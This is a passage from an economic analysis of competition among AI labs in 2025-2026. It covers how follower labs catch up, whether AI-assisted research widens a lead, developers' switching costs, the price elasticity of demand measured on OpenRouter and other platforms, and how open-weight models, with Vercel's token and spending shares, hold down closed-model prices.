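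Growth rates offer a rough check on the model. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for leading AI systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over fifteen years. By Menlo's estimate, which is probably too high, the market grew 5.4-fold in 2026. If both rates held for a year, the model implies room for about a third more firms. But the three largest labs' combined share of API spending rose. Fixed costs may have recently grown faster than the earlier trend, or entry may take longer than a year. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether the required investment or the expected profits will grow faster.

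### Scope, chips, data and talent

Korinek and Vipra accept that competition between labs was fierce when they wrote, but they argue about how it could end. They compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many companies entered and lost money for years before most gave up, leaving one or a few to earn monopoly profits.

Economies of scope are the best-supported part of the case. One model can edit text, plan a holiday, find errors in code and answer questions about health. Adapting it to a new field adds a fixed cost, but a much smaller one than pretraining. A lab that already has a strong general model can therefore enter law or medicine at little extra cost, while a specialist company has to build or rent a model. Sutton's result also depends on these economies of scope.

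Some firms are excluded because they lack access to chips and capital. Nvidia had about 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, according to a bank's estimate quoted by Korinek and Vipra. That year the founders of Inflection, Adept and Character.ai left for Microsoft, Amazon and Google respectively, in deals that resembled takeovers. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of training was an important reason. But Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding, so a founder who could raise the money was still able to compete. The sums involved have grown since. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the capital Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

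User data is a weaker explanation for the small number of suppliers. A lab with more customers sees more requests and can use some of them to improve its models, which might attract still more customers. Korinek and Vipra say this was not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from user data can help the firm that is behind if each additional batch of data is worth much less than the last. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that any lasting data advantage comes from the records a company builds up by serving particular customers, and those records often belong to the customer.

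The scarcity of skilled researchers favours the leading companies, because they want to work where chips are plentiful and alongside other good researchers. An entrant usually has to hire them from an established lab and pay them extra to move. Higher salaries don't quickly produce many more researchers, because the expertise takes years to acquire.

Changes in the market since the paper first appeared are a reason for caution about these arguments. The first version, in September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and ratings based on users' preferences gave OpenAI's best model only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked lab's. Economies of scale persisted, but followers had found it cheaper to reach a level that another lab had already reached.

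### How followers catch up

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites three estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. They range from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. At those rates, if the leader spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model this year, a follower will be able to match it next year for $250 million to $350 million, even if chips don't get cheaper.

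Much of the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance comes from published work. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44, and anyone can use them. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of many design improvements was to make very large training runs possible.

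A small lab with good methods can find large savings in training without having 100,000 chips. In September 2026 the startup Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) also reports that a run costing about $4 million beat every public open-weight base model at predicting text. The comparison excludes OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models and covers only training before reinforcement learning, so Magic had not built a rival to their products for $4 million.

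However, some savings depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that bring little or no benefit in small training runs but a large benefit in big ones. A lab with few chips may read about such a method and gain almost nothing from using it. It may also fail to discover the method itself, because the method looks useless in small experiments.

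Knowledge of how to build frontier models spreads through people who change companies as well as through published papers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk helped to found OpenAI before starting xAI. Such moves matter more now than they did before 2022, because most labs described their model designs fairly freely then and have since become secretive. The scarcity of researchers makes entry expensive, but each successful hire brings experience that the old employer paid for.

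A follower can also train its model on a leading model's answers to a large number of questions, a technique called distillation. The leading labs forbid customers to build competing models this way, but they can't easily tell such a customer from an ordinary heavy user. Because distillation copies an existing model, it helps a lab close most of its gap with the leaders but does little to put it ahead of them.

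The resulting lag is several months. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, an open-weight model first caught up in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. By then OpenAI had reopened the gap with o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out. Four to seven months is a crude estimate from two cases, but it is consistent with the gap in December 2026, when the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

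A lead is worth less when competitors catch up that quickly. If a lab spends $5 billion on a model that stays ahead for six months, it has to earn about $830 million extra a month to recover the money in that time. It may keep some customers afterwards out of habit or because switching is inconvenient. To keep the others, it has to train another model, and only the few firms that can afford to keep doing so remain at the frontier.

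### Whether AI-assisted research widens the lead

The discussion so far assumes that people do the research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, and so could pull further ahead. They say this depends on further progress not becoming harder too quickly.

By Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is "closing the loop", which means using AI to develop better AI, and the company warns investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The filing is good evidence of what Anthropic intends, although a company raising money for research would be expected to say the same.

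AI already appears to speed up model development. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. According to an article summarised in *Notes* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions. More code does not translate directly into better models, because experiments also need chips.

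In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published evidence on pace in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

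*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, compares 13 models since GPT-3.5 by their loss on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. A lower loss means that a model predicts the code better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. These results supersede the claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, written in March, that pretraining had largely run its course as a source of advantage.

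In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the score hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw gives an explanation that fits this pattern and is more ordinary than crediting AI research assistants. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. The test sample was also small, so part of the pattern may come from the measurement.

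Pretraining accounts for only part of a model's ability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), includes the company's own loss curve and the same caveat.

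If the faster pace lasts, a follower that stays six months behind will lag further in quality. At OpenAI's old rate, a six-month lag meant a difference of about 1 per cent in the typical probability of the correct token. At the new rate, it means about 8 per cent. Customers who need the best model would have more reason to pay for it, which would favour the leading company.

But the follower may speed up too, and the best available comparison suggests that this has happened. A later post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares the labs on a broad index of capability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, after which Anthropic caught up. On this reading, each lab sped up once, perhaps from the same technique, and the lab that did so later went on to take the lead.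 That should have been harder if OpenAI's advantage were self-reinforcing.

AI-assisted research would widen the lead only if the leader's tools were much better than those its rivals could get. Labs sell their models, so a rival can often rent something close to what the leader's own researchers use. A lab has an exclusive advantage only in the models it keeps to itself, and OpenAI has had an internal model ahead of GPT-6.2. The longer labs hold back their best models, the stronger the feedback argument becomes. Labs also need chips to run experiments, even if AI systems do the research. For now, the argument therefore better explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might pull away from smaller labs than why one of the three might pull away from the other two.

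## How easily developers switch between models

When a rival matches a lab's best model, the lab may still keep customers who find it inconvenient to leave. A switching cost is the money, time or quality a customer loses by changing provider. It is close to zero for a simple program but can be considerable for a company that has built its work around one model. Much of the evidence on customer behaviour comes from OpenRouter, which accounts for just under 1 per cent of the market for running models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

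### What a developer has to change

Changing the API call is the easy part of switching models. The developer replaces the old lab's web address, access key and model name, and adjusts any settings that the two labs define differently. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026) that a firm that wants to adopt a model "needs an API key and a few lines of code". Through a gateway, the developer may only have to change the model's name, because the gateway uses one format for all models. OpenRouter, one such gateway, charges 5.5 per cent on the credit that customers buy.

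Prompts take longer to adapt because developers usually refine them by trial and error on one model, and wording that works there may produce answers of the wrong length or format on another. Developers then have to rerun their tests. A script can compare the new model's answers with the old ones if the program sorts emails into ten categories, but someone has to read the letters if it drafts legal correspondence.

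Switching models also means giving up stored text. If an agent has built up 50,000 tokens of notes and documents on Claude Fable 5.2, rereading them from storage costs 1 cent at each step. GPT-6.2 Astra has nothing stored, so its first reading costs 40 cents. Developers can avoid this extra cost by waiting until the task ends to switch, so it mainly affects programs that choose a model at each step. It also does little to deter developers from switching to a much cheaper model. Willison lists GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, Luna could read all 50,000 tokens for half a cent, less than the cost of rereading them from storage on Fable.

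A company that moves to another lab may lose its volume discount. If the discount came with a minimum spend, the company still owes the old lab the remainder.

Most of the work of switching grows when the model runs an agent. An agent uses tools such as databases and code editors, and the developer has to describe each tool so that the model uses it reliably. A new model may call the wrong tool or fill in a request incorrectly. Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake completes 100 steps without error 61 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that falls to 37 per cent. A test of single answers could easily miss the difference, so the developer has to test whole tasks. The tokens for a thousand sessions like Anthropic's 58-cent example would cost only $580, but judging the results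 takes more of people's time. Editing the code may get easier, though, since a coding agent can do much of it.

PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, argues that switching costs protect Anthropic because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is so deeply embedded in the systems companies use to test and release software that changing the model would not displace it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months and expects switching costs to last longer. This is an analyst's judgement about one product, so it needs checking against what customers do.

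### What happens when a new model comes out

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines customers' behaviour around three releases to see whether models are interchangeable or different enough for labs to avoid a price war. Fradkin collected daily token counts from OpenRouter's public pages between 11 January and 11 April 2025, and kept 249 models after removing old ones and merging duplicates.

Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. Otherwise the releases had different effects:

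- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet**, then a frontier model, took over from Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of rival models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta showed no obvious change.
- **Gemini 2.0 Flash**, a fast and cheap Google model, soon had more use than any of the models Fradkin compared it with. None of them declined, so Fradkin inferred that it had enlarged the market.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro**, Google's frontier model, also grew without an obvious loss elsewhere, but at first OpenRouter's users could get only a free version with limits on use.

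Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed popular although it cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without its reasoning mode, it also scored 60.4 per cent on a coding benchmark, against Gemini's 72.9. Fradkin could not tell whether it stayed popular because of strengths the benchmark did not measure, a better brand or a closer fit with popular coding tools.

The method attributes any change in usage around a model's release to the release, even if something else caused it. If a large app had joined OpenRouter that week, its traffic would have looked like growth caused by the new model. Flat use of rival models is also weak evidence that nobody left them, because newcomers could easily have replaced customers who switched. OpenRouter's daily traffic grew from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion during the study.

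*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, replaced this study in December 2025, using a longer run of OpenRouter data and adding records from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The same pattern appeared when Claude 4 Sonnet came out. Its gains closely matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's losses, although many customers kept using the older model. The new study also covered the full release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model flattened as Gemini grew, but there was no break at the release date that would clearly indicate switching.

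The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 per cent of its tokens, and none of them had existed in February. The leading lab also changed during the year. Anthropic reached 50 per cent of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI took the lead after releasing a cheap coding model in late August.

The 2026 journal article uses only OpenRouter data. Its four main findings still include frequent turnover and differences between models that matter to customers, but no longer include sensitivity to price or multihoming, which in these studies means using several models at the same time. The estimates below therefore come from the 2025 version.

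### Why apps use many models and most firms rely on one

Fradkin found that multihoming, the use of more than one model, was common in four popular apps, two for programming and two for chatting with fictional characters. In both coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Multihoming appears less common on Azure, where Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use.

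Both findings can be true because an app's usage combines the choices of many customers. Thousands of programmers use the same coding app, and each can choose a model. If half always chose Claude and the other half always chose Gemini, the app would appear to multihome although none of its users did. The Azure records track usage by firm, and firms are closer to the buyers whose loyalty matters to a lab.

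The Azure figures have the opposite weakness. They end in June 2025, before Azure sold Anthropic's models, and mostly cover OpenAI's. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would count as using one model, while one that used two OpenAI models would count as multihoming even though it depended on a single lab. The data therefore show that firms tended to settle on one model within Azure, but provide little evidence of how many used models from several labs.

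Payment data suggest that many businesses buy from more than one AI lab. Among businesses on Ramp in October 2026, 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both labs, which is half of all the businesses that paid for AI. However, they may have paid one of the two only a little.

Demirer and colleagues interpret the small second share as experimentation. But a firm that has already approved a second lab's contract and security and tried its models on real work can switch more quickly if the first lab raises prices or falls behind. The share of firms on Azure using several models rose from about 25 to 50 per cent in the two years to mid-2025.

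### How customers respond to prices

Economists measure sensitivity to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. At an elasticity of −1, a 1 per cent price cut raises use by about 1 per cent and leaves spending roughly unchanged. If use rises by more than that, spending increases.

Two studies of OpenRouter seem to differ by a factor of nearly twenty on how strongly use responds to price. Demirer and colleagues put the short-run price elasticity at −1.11. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. That would be an elasticity of about −0.06.

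The second figure comes from a line drawn through a chart that plots different models' use against their price. Better models tend to cost more, so quality hides the effect of price. Suppose that, at equal prices, customers would use a strong model twice as much as a weak one, and that doubling a model's price halves its use. If the strong model costs twice as much, both are used equally. The line through the two points is flat, even though doubling either model's price would halve its use. Aubakirova and colleagues say that they do not analyse causality, but they also conclude from the flat line that demand is relatively insensitive to price, a conclusion the chart can't support.

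Demirer and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. The model is identical, so its quality can't explain why one host gets more traffic. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(tokens) = β × ln(price) + effects of speed, waiting time and other features

where β is the elasticity. When they compared different models, β was −0.55. When they compared hosts of the same model, it was about −1.1, as one would expect if quality had been hiding part of the effect.

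The margin of error for the −1.11 estimate runs from roughly −0.7 to −1.5. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host automatically and takes price into account, so some of the response to price comes from the software rather than from customers. More importantly, the estimate measures how readily customers change hosts, which requires no new prompts or tests. It doesn't show how many would leave Claude for GPT if Claude became more expensive.

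Labs tend to leave a closed model's price alone after launch, so there are few chances to see how developers respond when it changes. In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a New York University thesis, Lisk (2026) found that changes in the price of individual models made up only about 0.02 per cent of all price variation. Lisk therefore grouped each lab's models into price classes and estimated an elasticity of −0.78 for these groups. The estimate changes to −1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter.

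A more stable result is that customers mostly switch from one closed model to another, or from one open-weight model to another. Lisk estimates that if the price of one closed product rises by 10 per cent, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3 per cent on average, and use of an open-weight product by less than 0.1 per cent. Open-weight models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, so customers evidently care about differences that the benchmarks don't measure.

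A direct test came in summer 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra. It left the stronger Sol at full price until 17 August. In OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, the company compared daily use before the discounts with use between 27 July and 14 August. The last two columns of the table follow from its figures:

| Model | Price cut | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
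|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | × 13.8 | × 1.4 | −1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | × 5.6 | × 2.2 | −1.9 |
| Sol | none | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | – |

The discount was only 50 per cent for the first three days, so the true spending figures are slightly higher. All three models came out on 9 July and might have grown anyway, but Sol's small rise suggests that such growth explains little of the change.

Some of the extra use came from developers switching models. Luna and Terra's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three quarters of that gain came from other labs' share. Most of those labs, though not Anthropic, still processed more tokens than before, so part of the gain was new work. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually sensitive to price. YipitData found that they moved to cheaper models much faster than other groups of customers in early 2026.

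Firms can also respond to lower prices by buying better models, which token counts don't capture. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a passage from the 2026 journal article reporting that firms did this so consistently that the average price they paid per token stayed fairly stable. The median capability score of the tokens they bought rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A lab can therefore lose a customer to a better model at the same price as well as to a cheaper one.

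### Which users stay

Aubakirova and colleagues also grouped users of each model by starting month and tracked how many came back. Of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40 per cent were active in the fifth month. Later groups of users of these two models left much faster. Only the first group of users of GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model, stayed in large numbers, and no group did so with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had seemed to enlarge the market.

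The study calls this the "glass slipper" effect and attributes it to customers who have a task that no existing model can do well enough. When a new model can do it, these customers build their systems around that model and have little reason to try the next one. Customers who don't find such a fit keep switching models.

This is plausible but unproven. Aubakirova and colleagues did not see what users asked the models to do, so they could not check whether the loyal groups had a newly solved task. People who try a model in its first weeks may simply be more serious users. Even in the most loyal groups, 60 per cent of users were inactive by the fifth month. Some DeepSeek users left and later returned. The researchers take this as a sign that these users had tried alternatives and preferred DeepSeek, but it also suggests that leaving and returning were both easy.

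Developers who stop using a model may stay with the same lab, however. Many who left Claude 4 Sonnet may have moved to its successor. In Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, 66 per cent of buyers had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23 per cent had made no change. The other 11 per cent, about 16 of the 150 respondents, might have switched vendors. The survey is now old, but its results fit the pattern around the Claude releases, where a new model mostly replaced its predecessor.

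Some customers kept using Luna and Terra after OpenRouter's August promotion ended and the models' prices doubled. The new prices were still below those at launch because OpenAI had also cut its list prices. About 32 per cent of the customers who had used the two models during the promotion used them again in the next six days. Total daily use was 38 per cent higher than the promotion's average, so the customers who stayed must have included some very large ones. Six days is too short to show whether they would keep using the models.

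### How long a lead lasts

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows that little of this loyalty is contractual. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and that customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering large customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, equal to roughly two months of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

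Most of Anthropic's revenue reportedly comes from models at most six months old. Existing customers may be upgrading quickly, but growth alone could produce much the same result. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. Steady growth at that pace would multiply revenue by 3.7 every six months, so 73 per cent of current revenue would have been added in the past six months. If all the new spending went to new models, they would earn most of the revenue even if no existing customer upgraded. In either case, Anthropic can't rely on an old model for most of its revenue for long.

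OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), which draws partly on Demirer and colleagues, reports that the number of developers whose models offer the best available combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years. Individual models typically hold that position for only a few months.

Customers don't always move each time, partly because these changes happen so quickly. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, a rival can do the same work for 20 per cent less, and moving costs $100,000 in staff time and testing. By moving, the company would save about $16,700 a month and recover its costs after six months. If its current lab is likely to match the offer within four months, it should stay. A lab that has fallen behind is therefore more likely to keep its customers if they expect it to catch up quickly.

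This protection is weaker for the largest buyers. A company that spends $10 million a year would recover the same moving cost in less than three weeks. Its moving cost is probably higher, but much of the work, such as rewriting a prompt or connecting a tool, doesn't depend on how often the program runs. A few heavy buyers account for most of the spending on Ramp, so they could shift a large part of the market even if most businesses didn't switch.

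Businesses can move their spending quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32 per cent from June to July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the growth seemed to come from increased share. OpenAI did not cut its list prices until 30 July, so the release of the GPT-5.6 models earlier that month is a more likely cause than price.

A lab can also lose share without losing customers. Menlo estimated that companies' annual spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. A lab that began with half of the market, kept all its revenue and won none of the new spending would have ended with 21 per cent. This helps explain how the leading lab could change while so few buyers reported switching. While spending grows this fast, a lab has to keep winning new work to hold its position. If growth slows, existing customers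 will make up more of the market, and switching costs will protect the leaders better than they do now.

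## Open-weight models and price competition

Any company may host an open-weight model, so many sellers can offer the same product. Closed labs avoid this competition because only they and their chosen cloud partners sell their models. But they still have to compete with open-weight models, and a customer who could get similar work done for a tenth of the price has reason to question paying more.

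### How a rival with few customers holds down a price

Companies that host the same open-weight model have little to compete on except price, so they undercut each other until the price falls to running cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. The price falls that far only if customers compare prices and each host has the capacity to serve everyone, so hosts can charge more when chips are scarce.

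A lab whose model is better than the open one can also charge more, but only up to a limit. Take a company that values a contract review at $10 if a closed model does it and $7 if an open-weight model does it. The open model costs $1, which would leave the company $6 better off. The closed lab has to leave it at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $4:

highest closed price = open price + value of the extra quality + cost of switching

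Switching is free in this example. If every customer is like this one and the lab charges just under $4, the open model has no market share, even though its availability keeps the lab from charging $10.

Real customers differ in how much they care about quality. Say that the extra value of the closed model is spread evenly among customers from nothing to D dollars, and that both models cost $1 to run. If the lab charges a premium of x dollars over the open model, a fraction 1 − x/D of customers will pay it, and the lab earns

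profit per potential customer = x × (1 − x/D)

This is largest when x is half of D. If D is $10, then the lab charges $6 and half of the customers buy from it. The closed model accounts for half of the usage and 86 per cent of the spending.

If the open model improves until D is only $4, the lab's best price falls to $3, and the lab still keeps half of the customers. The open model has halved the lab's price without changing its own share of use. Real markets have several closed labs and customers who vary less neatly, but an open model's share of tokens is still a poor measure of how much it restrains prices.

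### How far prices have fallen

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. Its price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. Depending on the task, the report found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

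Typical list prices, however, have hardly moved since 2023 for either open or closed models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue. Both findings can hold because labs usually sell a better model at about the old price instead of the same model for less. Customers who need only last year's ability therefore save a great deal, while those who always want the best model pay roughly what they did before.

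The discount on open-weight models depends on which models are compared. On OpenRouter they have cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability. Part of that gap probably arises because labs rarely cut a closed model's price after launch, and a new open model often matches a closed one that is several months old. Among the strongest models the gap is much smaller. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 per cent cheaper than GPT-5.2, for a mix of nine input tokens to each output token, though the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 per cent cheaper.

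Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for September. The best open model was three points behind the closed leader on an index of ability, at 60 per cent of the price. It was two points behind Claude Fable 5, at 30 per cent of the price. So an open model that gets close to the frontier also tends to cost more, partly because the strongest open models are very large and therefore expensive to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

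It is less clear whether the gap between open and closed prices is closing. The Stochastic Parrot puts closed models at a median of 5.6 times the price of open ones, without adjusting for ability. The margin of error on the trend allows for anything from a gap that shrinks by 23 per cent a year to one that grows by 86 per cent, so the headline claim that the gap hasn't moved in three and a half years is too strong.

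### Vercel's index and the summer of 2026

The best record of what customers did with these prices comes from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Its gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month, mostly from finished products rather than experiments. In December 2025 open-weight models processed less than 10 per cent of those tokens, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports. By August 2026 they processed 56 per cent and took in 14 per cent of estimated spending. The average price of a closed token relative to an open one follows from those shares:

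(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) = 7.8

The same sum for the two months before gives this table:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | over 9.8 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

The June shares come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

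Open-weight models' share of spending grew in July, after months in which they had gained tokens but almost no money. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) attributes more than 90 per cent of that growth to two Chinese labs, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July for long agent tasks, and the model's daily volume tripled between its first week and the end of the month. Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 for similar work in June. Customers used both models heavily at more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token. Little of K3's traffic came from older Kimi models, whose volume fell only slightly.

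DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1 per cent in April to a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40 per cent to 11 per cent. Much of this shift happened in consumer products such as personal assistants, where DeepSeek took most of the share that Google lost. But DeepSeek's share of spending barely moved, because its V4 Flash model is so cheap.

Anthropic hardly suffered, receiving 65 per cent of spending in July for 30 per cent of the tokens. Its tokens cost 4.4 times as much on average as those of all other labs, up from 3.4 times in June. In coding agents, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the volume, but Anthropic received more than 80 per cent of the spending.

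Open-weight models' share of spending rose again in August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put their share of tokens above 70 per cent in October. But Kimi K3 did not become a standard choice. In Vercel's *AI model leaderboards*, which rank models by how many teams used them between mid-August and mid-November, nine of the top ten came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none from Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. The tenth had 7 per cent of teams, so no model from those three labs can have reached more than that. A fairly small number of heavy users must account for much of the open-weight traffic. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) likewise reported that in June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production.

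*Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the average price per token on the gateway fell by 13.6 per cent in July and by a further 23.2 per cent in August, mostly because customers changed which models they used. Vercel calculates that July's average would have been flat with June's mix of models. For August, the shares above imply that the average open token became about 20 per cent cheaper and the average closed token about 5 per cent more expensive. The closed average could have risen without any lab raising its prices, because it goes up when customers of the cheapest closed models switch to open ones.

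Between June and July the median team's cost per token fell by only 2.9 per cent, but a quarter of teams cut theirs by more than 30 per cent and another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more. Costs tended to fall for teams that had been paying well above the average and rise for those paying below it.

Vercel values every request at the lab's list price, which ignores both the discounts that large customers negotiate with closed labs and the lower prices of rival hosts. It also treats only four labs as open-weight, so it counts even open-weight models from Meta or Mistral as closed. Its gateway customers may not be typical either, since they can change models with one line of code. In Menlo's survey, open-weight models made up only 19 per cent of American companies' use. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measures of open-model adoption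 "incredibly imprecise". The large cloud companies probably host a lot of open-model use, but Lambert hasn't seen them publish figures by type of model.

### Why customers pay eight times as much

The price of a token is only part of what a piece of work costs. If somebody has to check the result, the cost of each success is

cost per finished task = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

The one-hour coding session costs 58 cents at Anthropic's list prices. If it succeeds nine times in ten and an engineer spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, each finished task costs $22.87. An open-weight model that does the same job for 10 cents but succeeds eight times in ten would cost $25.13 per finished task. The open model would be 83 per cent cheaper per session but 10 per cent more expensive per finished task. If a program could check the work at no cost, a finished task would cost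 64 cents with Anthropic's model and 13 cents with the open one.

This explains much of Vercel's data, in which the cheapest models took over consumer assistants while Anthropic kept most of the spending on coding. It also helps explain why a few points on a benchmark can be worth so much, since many failures only appear in long tasks. Mozilla estimates that open models take about four months to match the task lengths closed models can handle. In its September measurement, both could do tasks of under eight hours, but only closed models could do tasks of eight to twelve hours.

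Security is harder to assess. Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, and some companies refuse to use them. When an American company hosts the model, the usual worry about sending data to China doesn't apply, but a customer might still fear hidden flaws or a future ban. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer and decided against it. Closed models carry political risk too. American export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June. When it returned on 1 July, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

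New open-weight models will soon provide a better test of how much nationality matters. *AI to ROI News & Analysis* reported in October that Mistral of France and the American company Reflection AI had released models on a par with the leading Chinese ones (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). If Western companies have avoided open weights mainly because the leading models are Chinese, these models should quickly take business from the closed labs. If the closed labs keep their premium, something other than nationality explains it.

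Companies also pay for support. A bank may want a contract with one supplier that is responsible for failures, and running an open model on its own machines means employing people who can keep it working. This matters less than it used to, because a company that hosts open models can supply both the contract and the engineers. The tools around a model may matter more. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, argued in August that much software for programmers still had to be adapted to work equally well with any model. Vercel sells access to all of them, so it would gain from that change.

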